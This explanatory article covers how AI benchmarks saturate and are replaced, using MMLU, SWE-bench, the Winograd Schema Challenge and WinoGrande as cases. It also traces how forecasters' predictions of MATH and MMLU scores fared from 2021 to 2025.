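# Benchmark succession and moving goalposts in forecasting AI progress

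## Why AI benchmarks are replaced and why forecasters care

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A typical benchmark has hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers, and a system's score is the percentage it gets right. Once the best systems score near the maximum, researchers usually write a harder test, called a successor benchmark, and report results on that instead. This matters to forecasters because benchmark scores are among the few facts about future AI systems that anyone can predict as a number and later check. When the test changes, forecasters may be unable to continue the trend they were extrapolating, settle a forecast they have already made, or agree on what the old result meant.

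Benchmarks have influenced the direction of AI research as well as measured its progress. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech test from the US defense research agency DARPA, on which the AI methods of the time could not beat simple statistical ones. The poor results helped cause a long funding shortage. A neural network's win by a wide margin on the image benchmark ImageNet ended the shortage in 2012. Language model benchmarks now appear and are beaten with what the magazine calls "clockwork regularity".

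In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) describes the history of one benchmark, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). It is a multiple-choice test on subjects from genetics to international law, where guessing earns 25%. The best language model scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Little room for improvement remained, since about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model could not legitimately score much above 93%. Developers stopped reporting MMLU scores. In early 2025, MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, co-authored a much harder test called Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best model at release scored 13.4%.

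Developers also drop benchmarks that turn out to be faulty. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and a model solves a problem if its code change passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company abandoned it. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, most often hidden tests that reject correct solutions. Every leading model the company probed could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory, a sign that they were in its training data.

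OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in its place, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, moved its public dashboard to the same test, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. Leading models' scores on the new test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the company's recommendation. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, reports more widely that tests their makers meant to be hard for years saturate within months.

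### How a forecast of a score works

A probabilistic forecast gives a range of possible values and a probability for each. The forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra published one on the blog Planned Obsolescence for the "time horizon" that METR, a Californian evaluation group, estimates for AI systems. A system's time horizon is roughly the length of programming task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Cotra's median for the longest horizon METR would report by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, meaning she thought a higher and a lower figure equally likely. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours, so she gave a one-in-five chance to anything lower. Her 80th percentile was beyond what METR could measure accurately, at perhaps 40 hours. Other forecasters divide the possible values into ranges and assign a probability to each, as traders on the play-money prediction market Manifold did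 for the question *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026*.

Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule grades the forecast. A common rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who gave 70% to an event that then occurred gets (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. A single score is weak evidence of skill, because careless forecasters are often lucky. It takes many settled questions to tell a well-judged 70% from a poorly judged 60%, so every question that fails to settle leaves less evidence for judging forecasters.

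Resolution criteria are the written rules for settling a forecasting question. In Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026), forecasters on a public website predict which developer will lead on Humanity's Last Exam. The question is settled by the Center for AI Safety's dashboard at about 5 p.m. Eastern time on the closing date. If two developers tie, the one whose model reached the score first wins. If a developer has merged with another company, its legal successor counts in its place.

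All of this assumes the test will still exist in its present form. Under the Manifold criteria, if METR issues an updated set of tasks that is a "clear successor" of comparable difficulty, the question resolves on the new set. Someone must still judge whether the new tasks are comparable. The criteria give the final decision to the forecaster Eli Lifland.

### What saturation means and how to measure it

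A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near its ceiling and their scores no longer tell them apart. People used the term loosely for years before Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, defined it with a formula and applied that formula to 60 text-based benchmarks. They began with tests that had appeared in at least five developers' reports and added others to fill gaps.

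Their calculation starts from the scores of the best model, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, written as fractions. Any score on a finite set of questions is a noisy estimate, so the gap between the two matters only in comparison with its standard error:

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

Here m is an "effective" number of questions, which the researchers set at the square root of the true number. They define the saturation index as exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE is the gap measured in standard errors. The index is 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the standard error. They call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high.

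Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on a test of 1,000 items. The effective size is √1000, or about 31.6, so the standard error is about 0.072. R is then 0.02/0.072, or about 0.28, which gives a very high index of about 0.93. If the formula used all 1,000 items instead, the standard error would be about 0.013, R about 1.56 and the index only 0.09, which falls in the study's "low" band.

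The categories therefore depend heavily on the square root. The researchers adopted it because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise look unsaturated however tightly the scores bunched. When they used the full item count instead, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them kept their category, so the ranking deserves more trust than the categories.

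By those labels, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. A few of the cases that the paper works through show the range:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth, in points | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (regularly refreshed questions) | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
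| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.70 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.40 | 1.23 | 0.22 |

The top two rows look similar but describe different conditions. On MATH-500, the five leading models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which left almost no room for improvement. On LiveBench, the leaders all scored around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this second condition stagnation, meaning that the leading models are statistically indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, and a new kind of model may widen the gaps between scores again. The index cannot separate the two conditions because its formula does not include the ceiling. The count of 29 therefore includes both tests that are used up and tests on which models are stuck for now. The difference matters a great deal to forecasters, because a used-up test can no longer measure progress, while scores on a stagnant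 one may soon jump.

The study found no detectable sign that tests last longer when their makers keep the questions secret, though many researchers expect this because developers cannot train on secret questions. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private (Akhtar and colleagues had counted eight in an earlier version of the paper), so a single benchmark shifts the saturation rate for that group by 25 percentage points. Secrecy could help a good deal without being detectable in such a small sample. The finding that larger tests saturate less also needs careful interpretation, because the formula gives a larger test a lower index for the same scores. Age was the other consistent predictor when the researchers analyzed all the properties together, and they consider it the strongest. In the raw data, 42.9% of benchmarks from the past two years were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more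 than five years old, a modest trend that was not statistically significant on its own.

Outsiders often infer that a benchmark is saturated when developers don't report scores on it, which is risky. Recent leading models have no published MMLU or MATH-500 score, but *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a developer may leave out a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons.

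*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an attempt to get more information from old benchmarks instead of replacing them with harder ones. The researchers took items that the three best earlier models had all solved, kept only correct solutions, and had a language model compare the written workings of newer and older models in pairs. They used these comparisons to predict how the newer models would do on harder items, with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that assigned every new model the older models' average. The method was weakest where forecasters would most want it to work, as judge models from late 2024 underrated the first "reasoning" models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

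### What a replacement can disturb

When a benchmark is replaced, forecasters first lose a continuous trend. They can extrapolate from five years of MMLU scores, but as Lee notes, there is no obvious way to convert an MMLU score into a Humanity's Last Exam score. The new trend starts with a single score near the floor, where scores tend to move slowly before they climb. Statistical linking can partly connect the two trends by estimating a common scale from systems tested on both benchmarks.

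Old questions may also become hard to settle. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, reviews a survey of 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk from medium to high. The median forecast was 40%. OpenAI then deleted the category from its framework, and the organizers had to void the question. This question didn't involve a benchmark, but forecasters have the same problem when a benchmark they made predictions about is discontinued.

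More often, the test stays in use but its name comes to mean something different. When the survey opened, "FrontierMath" meant a set of very hard mathematics problems in three tiers. Epoch AI added a harder fourth tier in summer 2025, so when Cotra reviewed her own answers on Planned Obsolescence, she had to specify that the old question concerned the first three.

Even an undisputed score can be hard to interpret. The survey's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but the year-end score was 80.9%. The forecasters may have overrated the models, or faulty questions may have held the score down. Epoch AI doubted the second explanation, citing analyses that put the error rate between 5% and 10%. OpenAI's audit suggests a higher rate, since it found faults in 59.4% of 138 problems, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole test. If no model could solve those problems legitimately,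 the highest achievable score was around 84%, below the median forecast.

Even that explanation is too simple, because Epoch AI had found that 87% of the problems were solved by at least one model. Some of the faulty problems must have been solvable, or else models solved them from memory, as OpenAI suspected when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The forecasters missed by seven points whichever explanation is right, but what they should learn from the miss depends on an audit of the test.

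### A new instrument or a moved criterion

Moving the goalposts means changing what would have counted as success or evidence after a criterion has been met. Researchers can replace a benchmark without doing this. For example, they can retire MMLU while accepting that models did what the test required and scoring every old forecast about it by the old rule. The goalposts move only when someone who had treated a certain score as significant says, once a model reaches it, that it never meant much.

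Replacing a test and discounting its old scores are easy to confuse because they often happen together, and because a good reason for the first can also be a good reason for the second. Akhtar and colleagues point out that models bunched near the ceiling of a valid test may simply have mastered the task. If the questions had leaked into training data, the same scores would be weaker evidence of ability. Discounting them for that reason is fair, provided that the evidence concerns the test itself and would have counted just as much had the models done badly. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro comes fairly close to this standard because it reported flaws that lower scores as well as flaws that raise them. Some tests were overly strict, while others had too little coverage and let incomplete solutions pass.

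Even when written criteria protect the grading of a forecast, people can still misremember what they expected when it was made. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to overstate how likely it seemed beforehand, and psychologists have studied it in experiments for decades. Replacing a benchmark might worsen this bias. Once the old test drops out of reports, newcomers know it only as something every model can do, and a score of 90% on MMLU could come to seem inevitable. But people might misremember their expectations just as badly if the old test were still in use. Testing whether replacement adds to the bias requires knowing what people predicted before the scores came in.

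## Winograd schemas and their successor WinoGrande

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a test of common sense. In early 2011, a critic wrote to one of Levesque's collaborators, predicting how AI systems would pass the test and why passing would mean little. AI systems passed it in 2019. WinoGrande, a successor benchmark, appeared the same year, and they passed it in early 2021.

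### The trophy and the suitcase

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two and contain a pronoun that refers to something different in each. The usual example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" means the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. The name comes from Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a pair about city councilmen who refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. A program receives one sentence from each pair, picked at random, and chooses which of two things the pronoun refers to, so guessing scores about 50%.

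Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern's *The Winograd Schema Challenge* sets out what makes a schema valid. The sentence must name two parties, and grammar must allow the pronoun to refer to either. Swapping one special word for another (such as "big" for "small") must reverse the answer. Readers should find the answer so obvious that they don't notice the ambiguity. Two further conditions exclude shortcuts. A sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant is invalid, because pills cannot be pregnant and a program could match "pregnant" to "women" without reading the rest. A sentence about a racecar that zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast is also invalid, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together in text. The paper calls a schema without such statistical giveaways "Google-proof".

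Their argument that the test required common sense relied largely on its paired sentences. Any clue that doesn't involve the special word, such as word order, points to the same party in both sentences, so it is wrong in one of them. To do better than guessing, they reasoned, a program must work out that an object doesn't fit if it is too big or the container is too small, which the sentence never states. They thought a system that stored such knowledge in a formal language and reasoned from it was most likely to succeed. They argued that a program that answered correctly would very probably be showing behavior "that we would say shows thinking in people".

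They were less clear about other ways of passing. They wrote "so be it" if statistical methods worked better, but they also held that a system using statistics alone would go against the spirit of the test. Such a system could still meet the written criterion.

### From chance to 90% in three years

The early score that people usually quote, 58% for the best entry in a 2016 competition, is a poor starting point for a trend. According to Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, the contest had two rounds, and only the second was to use Winograd schemas. The first consisted of 60 ordinary pronoun problems, mostly from existing books and articles, and none of the six systems did well enough to advance. Two systems by Quan Liu, of the University of Science and Technology of China, got 58.33%, or 35 right answers, but only after the organizers corrected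 a punctuation problem in the input files. The top score in the original run was 48.33%. Random guessing on 60 two-way problems would get at least 35 right about one time in eight.

Later researchers mostly used a collection of 273 schema sentences, on which Liu's method scored 52.8%. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, collected the results on that set:

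| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Liu's competition method | 52.8% |
| 2018 | Custom-built language models | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, an OpenAI language model | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, a Google language model, with extra training on similar problems | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, Facebook's improved version of BERT, trained on WinoGrande | 90.1% |

Humans scored 92.1% and 96.5% in two studies. A straight line through the AI scores from 2016 and May 2019 reaches 90% in late 2021, about two years after AI systems reached that score.

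Results in the WinoGrande paper help to explain the jump. With extra training on an older set of 1,886 similar problems, BERT scored 72.2% on the original Winograd schemas and RoBERTa scored 83.1%. Training RoBERTa on WinoGrande instead raised its score to 90.1%. The better model therefore added about eleven points and the new training data seven, so WinoGrande helped to raise scores on the test it was meant to replace.

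The organizers planned another contest for 2018, but the 2016 one was the last. Forecasters on Metaculus' *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016) gave a 33% chance of significant progress, and those on Anthony's *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2018) predicted a top score of 88.7. Both questions resolved as ambiguous because there was no contest to record the progress AI systems had made.

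### Building WinoGrande

By 2019 language models were scoring around 90% on variants of the Winograd Schema Challenge. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) asked whether the models had acquired common sense or had learned accidental patterns in the questions. They argued that even experts repeat themselves without noticing when they write questions. They built a much larger collection of questions and an algorithm to remove the patterns.

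Crowdworkers earned $0.40 for each pair of twin sentences they wrote for WinoGrande. To keep the topics varied, each worker had to include a word from a randomly assigned how-to article. The sentences had to be 15 to 30 words long, and the twins had to share at least 70% of their words. Workers wrote about 77,000 questions. Three other workers checked each one. A question passed if most of them answered it correctly, they found the answer unambiguous, and the words near the pronoun were not enough to answer it. About 53,000 questions passed.

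The next stage was adversarial filtering, which means building a test by discarding the items that chosen AI systems answer correctly. The researchers called their version AFLite. It works as follows:

1. Take 6,000 of the valid questions, use them to train RoBERTa on the task, and then discard them.
2. Use the trained model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
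3. Train 64 simple linear classifiers to predict the answer from the embedding, each on a different random sample of 10,000 questions. Let each classifier predict the answers to the questions outside its sample.
4. Give each question a score, equal to the share of these predictions that were correct.
5. Delete the 500 highest-scoring questions, counting only those that score 0.75 or more. Repeat from step 3 until fewer than 500 questions qualify or fewer than 10,000 remain.

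In the first round, a question receives about 50 predictions on average, so it becomes eligible for deletion if about 38 are correct. In one deleted pair, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was very weak in one version and very strong in the other. A classifier can answer by matching the favorable word, "strong," with the favorable description, climbing advanced walls. But the filter can't distinguish questions with this kind of shortcut from questions that RoBERTa had worked out properly, because the embedding may reveal the answer in both cases.

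The filter kept 12,282 questions, about a quarter of its input. The researchers also used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far apart the embeddings for the two possible answers were. Filtering reduced it from 2.53 to 0.12, while deleting questions at random left it at 2.51. People still got 94.0% of the questions right, while RoBERTa, the best model, got 79.1%.

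Even that score depended on the deleted questions. Sakaguchi and colleagues put about 31,000 of them back into the training set, and when RoBERTa trained only on the 9,248 filtered questions, it did no better than chance. Trained on a similar number from the fuller set (10,234), it scored 74.7%. Perhaps the model needed some easy examples to learn the task, or perhaps the test still contained patterns that the model could learn from the deleted questions.

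### How soon WinoGrande fell

Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated from RoBERTa's learning curve that the models of the time would need more than 118,000 training questions to match people, nearly three times as many as they had. But the next improvements came mainly from larger models and other datasets. The best score rose to 89.4% in 2020. Then, in *UNICORN on RAINBOW*, Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) trained a Google model with 11 billion parameters on five other common-sense datasets and then on WinoGrande. Their system, UNICORN, which three of WinoGrande's four authors worked on, reached 91.2% twenty months after WinoGrande appeared.

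Lourie and colleagues report 86.6% for UNICORN, a figure that summarizes accuracy over training sets of increasing size and can easily be mistaken for a decline from 89.4%. UNICORN's accuracy with the full training set is 91.2%, still 2.8 points below the human score.

Kocijan and colleagues found that many WinoGrande questions weren't valid schemas. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the program must say who had terrible nerves. In another, square tablecloths will not cover round tables, and the program must say which of the two were square. The filter had also often deleted one twin and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining questions had no twin, while Sakaguchi and colleagues had reported a third. A question without its twin lacks the safeguard that Levesque had relied on.

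Sakaguchi and colleagues expected WinoGrande to need successors too. They argued that AI researchers should replace fixed benchmarks with datasets that evolve as models improve. This may keep a test useful for comparing the latest models, but forecasters lose their continuous trend.

### What the authors took back

Davis and Morgenstern, who helped create the challenge, and Vid Kocijan, who led the work on the system that scored 72.5%, all contributed to the 2022 retrospective. It lists several assumptions that they now consider false. One was that schemas would be easy to write in large numbers, but Davis could manage only about three an hour, and the public collection never reached 300 sentences. Another was that it would be easy to check whether a schema met the conditions. But "Google-proof" had no fixed meaning, because it depended on which texts one searched, and search results changed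 between users and over time.

The more serious errors concern what a pass would mean. The authors had assumed that a system needs common-sense knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to, and that a system able to solve the schemas would have common sense more generally and could act intelligently. They now reject all of these assumptions. They conclude that the challenge was natural for people and easy to score, but was not an adequate test of common-sense reasoning.

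The authors have moved the goalposts, but they state their old position and explain why they now think it was wrong, so readers can still hold them to the original claim. Two years earlier, Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches*, had called Google-proofness the "least achievable constraint", citing the success of statistical language models.

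### How much of the score was an artifact

The retrospective relies heavily on *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) for evidence that the high scores were misleading. The paper offers three explanations for the apparent progress: lax scoring, artifacts (accidental patterns that give away answers) and leakage of knowledge from large training sets.

"Back to Square One" (Elazar et al., 2021) gave credit only when a model answered both twin sentences correctly, which lowers the chance score from 50% to 25%. Under this rule, RoBERTa's score on the original schemas fell from 89.7% to 79.4%. The paper also tested for artifacts by removing both candidates from each sentence, leaving fragments like "doesn't fit into because it is too large". Nobody should be able to answer these, but RoBERTa got both twins right in 40.4% of pairs. On WinoGrande it did so in 31.1%, which is closer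 to chance.

Researchers tested for leakage using models that had not been trained on schemas. They replaced the pronoun with the correct party, hid the special word that determines the answer, and checked which option the model preferred in the gap, such as "large" or "small". On WinoGrande, the best of six models got 20.8% of pairs right, slightly below chance. The researchers concluded that models trained on schemas had learned most of their apparent common sense from that training data.

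Their own numbers support a weaker conclusion for the original schemas. The stricter score of 79.4% means RoBERTa got both twins right in 108 of 136 pairs. A clue that doesn't involve the special word could never get both right. Word association explains little of the score either. Other researchers had identified 37 of the 273 sentences as solvable by association, and without them RoBERTa still scored 89.5%. Even with no schema training, the best model got 57.6% of the original pairs right, more than twice the chance rate. Elazar and colleagues reasonably gave more weight to the WinoGrande result because the original set contained more artifacts, but their statement that all the models "perform randomly" holds only for WinoGrande.

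Kocijan and colleagues also tested only BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, ALBERT, and they acknowledge that their critique doesn't address later systems that did well without supervised training. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the original schemas after seeing at most a few dozen examples. Its training text included some of the questions, a simpler kind of leakage that may have raised its score.

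### Warnings before the result

Critics doubted the value of passing the challenge long before any system came close. On February 5, 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that it would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the challenge without solving understanding. He liked Winograd's example but considered it one type among thousands. He expected engineers to look for tricks that worked on this narrow problem, and few of them to go on to the deeper one.

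After Morgenstern presented the challenge at a conference in 2012, Craig Boutilier said that such challenges usually get solved sooner or later. He asked its creators whether a system's success would, by itself, convince them that the system was intelligent. His question is a useful check for any benchmark, because answering it commits people to an interpretation before they see the score.

Kocijan and colleagues recall other warnings. In 2011 Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built his system, though its score of 72.5% was still some twenty points below human performance. In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others wanted systems to explain their answers, but the organizers decided against this because they had no clear way to grade explanations.

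Hofstadter's email is stronger evidence than Boutilier's and Hovy's remarks, because it has a date and Kocijan and colleagues quote it at length. They report the remarks from memory, years later and knowing the outcome, and people may more readily remember warnings that came true. The email still shows that at least one critic who thought little of a pass was not moving the goalposts, since he had predicted as much eight years earlier.

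According to the retrospective, Hofstadter and the others "all turned out to be correct". That is too generous to Hofstadter. He foresaw a success that would leave people doubting whether the system understood anything, but he expected it to come from techniques aimed at one narrow puzzle. Instead, a general language model succeeded with some extra training, and GPT-3 came close to the record with hardly any.

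### Did later models overtake the retrospective?

Kocijan and colleagues argued that passing the test doesn't prove common sense, and that AI systems at the time still lacked reliable common sense. Only the second claim can become outdated as models improve. They supported it with examples of language models giving nonsensical answers, and with studies in which models that solved schemas could not pick out the correct explanation. They also wrote that successful AI applications avoided the need for common sense "almost without exception".

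That description is out of date, because people now ask general-purpose assistants everyday questions in their own words, and an assistant with no control over the questions can't avoid those that require common sense. WinoGrande scores have also risen without the training that Elazar and colleagues objected to. Given only a few examples, GPT-3 scored 77.7% and GPT-4 scored 87.5%. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists GPT-4's score beside 83.7% for Gemma 2, a much smaller Google model. The answers may still have leaked into training data, because researchers usually report results on questions whose answers are public.

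Kocijan and colleagues proposed replacement tasks that would test the claim more fairly. A system would read a long document and answer free-form questions about it, or carry out a new task from verbal instructions. The high scores on SWE-bench Pro, where models work from written descriptions of software problems, are some evidence that AI can follow such instructions. For reading long documents, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that AI will read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030 at 99.8%.

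Neither is conclusive. Programming is far from the physical situations, such as a pot falling off a counter, where the authors most expected AI to fail, and a forecast is weaker evidence than a result. But both are evidence against the view that success on Winograd schemas had little to do with wider progress. RoBERTa may well have reached 90.1% in 2019 without much common sense, but the jump was still a useful sign of how quickly language models were improving.

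## Forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores, 2021 to 2025

Forecasters learned little from the Winograd predictions because the contests that would have settled them never took place. The record for MATH and MMLU is much better. Researchers kept using both tests, with the same questions, until models came close to the top score, and several groups predicted scores for the same dates. The early predictions were far too low. Because the scale stayed the same, forecasters could measure the error and try to correct it a year later.

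### What the tests' authors expected

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. In one, the solver must work out how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. The answer is seven, counting one pair of yellows and six pairs of different colors. Models must produce the answer without a list of options, and a program checks it against the correct one.

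The best model scored 6.9% on MATH. Six university students each had an hour to solve 20 of the problems and had to calculate by hand. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

The authors did not expect larger models to close this gap. A model with 0.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) scored 5.4%, and one fifteen times larger scored 6.9%, a gain of about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases, which matches the authors' estimate of around 10³⁵ parameters. They called this impractical and concluded that researchers would need new algorithms.

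They fitted their line to models that differed in size by a factor of fifteen, then extended it by 26 powers of ten. They also assumed that training methods would stay the same. When they had a model write a step-by-step solution before answering, its accuracy fell to 5.3%, perhaps because early mistakes led to later ones. They suggested that written solutions might help once models made fewer such mistakes. Two years later, however, training on worked solutions was probably one of the main sources of progress on MATH.

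MMLU is a few months older than MATH. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, took its questions on 57 subjects from freely available sources such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. They reported that crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%, and estimated that experts would score 89.8%. For the expert estimate, they used 95th-percentile scores on the real exams, and educated guesses where those were unavailable.

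"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, reported a score of 43.9% for the largest version of GPT-3, and people usually start the MMLU trend there. The three smaller versions did about as well as guessing. UnifiedQA, a smaller model with extra training on other question sets, scored 48.9%. Dan Hendrycks and his coauthors were unsure whether scaling alone would solve the test, because developers might run out of text on specialized subjects. They thought MMLU would probably be "an enduring and informative goalpost".

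### The first Hypermind round

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher who had co-authored MATH and MMLU, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Participants gave probability distributions for the best score on MATH, MMLU, and two computer vision benchmarks on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, or about $80 for each of the 60 to 70 participants.

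| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (classifying deliberately altered images) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Cotra and Kelsey Piper, writing on Planned Obsolescence, note that the forecasters had considered any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. But the forecasters overestimated progress on altered images, so they were not simply pessimistic about AI.

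Minerva, a Google language model with additional training on mathematical text, set the MATH record. Google published it on June 30, 2022, the date the forecasts were for. The previous best score was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly optimistic.

A single year's result is therefore weak evidence about the forecasters' judgment. Their predictions for later years are better evidence, because the questions were about the highest score so far, which can only rise.

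| Date | Hypermind forecast for MATH, made in 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

Minerva beat the forecast for 2024 two years early, and the 2023 record beat the forecast for 2025, also two years early. Changing the publication date by a day or a month would not make either forecast correct.

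Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had been careless or unskilled. The prizes were small, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, to predict the 2026 MATH score with no such limit. Minerva's score of 50.3%, reached four years earlier, was around the group's 75th percentile for 2026. Eli Lifland, who had posted his own predictions for the contest, gave a 90% chance that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile if the interface had been better. He gave a 40% chance that wider limits would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval.

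There is no comparable set of forecasts by AI researchers from 2021. Steinhardt found the crowd's forecasts surprisingly bold. He wrote that year that he would be "pretty impressed" by a system that solved more than half of the MATH problems and "super-impressed" by one that solved 80%. He believed most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

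The surviving records offer only weak evidence for the common view that machine learning researchers forecast better in the contest's second year. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments) both underestimated progress at first, and machine learning researchers had improved by the second year. The first-year evidence about researchers consists of Steinhardt's own reaction and informal conversations, while the second-year evidence comes mostly from other people, who made formal predictions with money at stake. Steinhardt thought that extra effort and self-selection might account for the difference. Researchers may well have learned from their initial underestimate, but he is the only one whose expectations are on record both before and after it.

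### The second round

Within days, the forecasting website Metaculus opened the same questions for the remaining dates, including *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, dated July 4, 2022. Steinhardt published his own forecasts and reasoning in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* on July 17. Hypermind's forecasters could revise theirs until August 14.

By June 30, 2023, the best MATH score was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. GPT-4 itself held the MMLU record with 86.4%. The MATH result fell at Steinhardt's 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, so his forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd had expected a little more progress on both and did slightly better overall. Hypermind's forecasters had the MATH result within their range but missed badly on MMLU again.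 Their median MMLU forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, though Steinhardt had pointed out that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself roughly equal at the top, followed by AI experts and then superforecasters from a separate tournament, with Hypermind last. The two middle places were provisional. The tournament forecasts were for 2024 and 2030, so he could only compare them with Metaculus forecasts for 2024 made a year later. The Metaculus forecasters saw a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. On MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%. If the original forecasts were well judged, all four figures should have been near 5%. Steinhardt acknowledged that the whole ranking depends on two benchmarks.

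He also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He guessed that about 11 points of the gain on MATH came from a larger model, more training data and a better balance between the two, that another 8 came from training on worked solutions, and that using less specifically mathematical training data lowered the score by about a point. If he is right, the MATH paper correctly predicted that progress would take new methods but greatly underrated scale. The MMLU paper had expressed uncertainty about scaling, which accounted for most of the gain on that benchmark.

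### How the later rounds ended

Nobody appears to have published a scoring of Hypermind's 2024 and 2025 forecasts. Metaculus moved the resolution date of its MATH question from June to August 2025, and the question was still unresolved in October. By then the answer was of little interest because the best models had come close to the benchmark's ceiling.

A similar question did resolve. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus users to predict the best result by January 1, 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, had reached about that level in September 2024. The crowd's 2021 forecast of 52% for mid-2025 was therefore at least 42 points too low.

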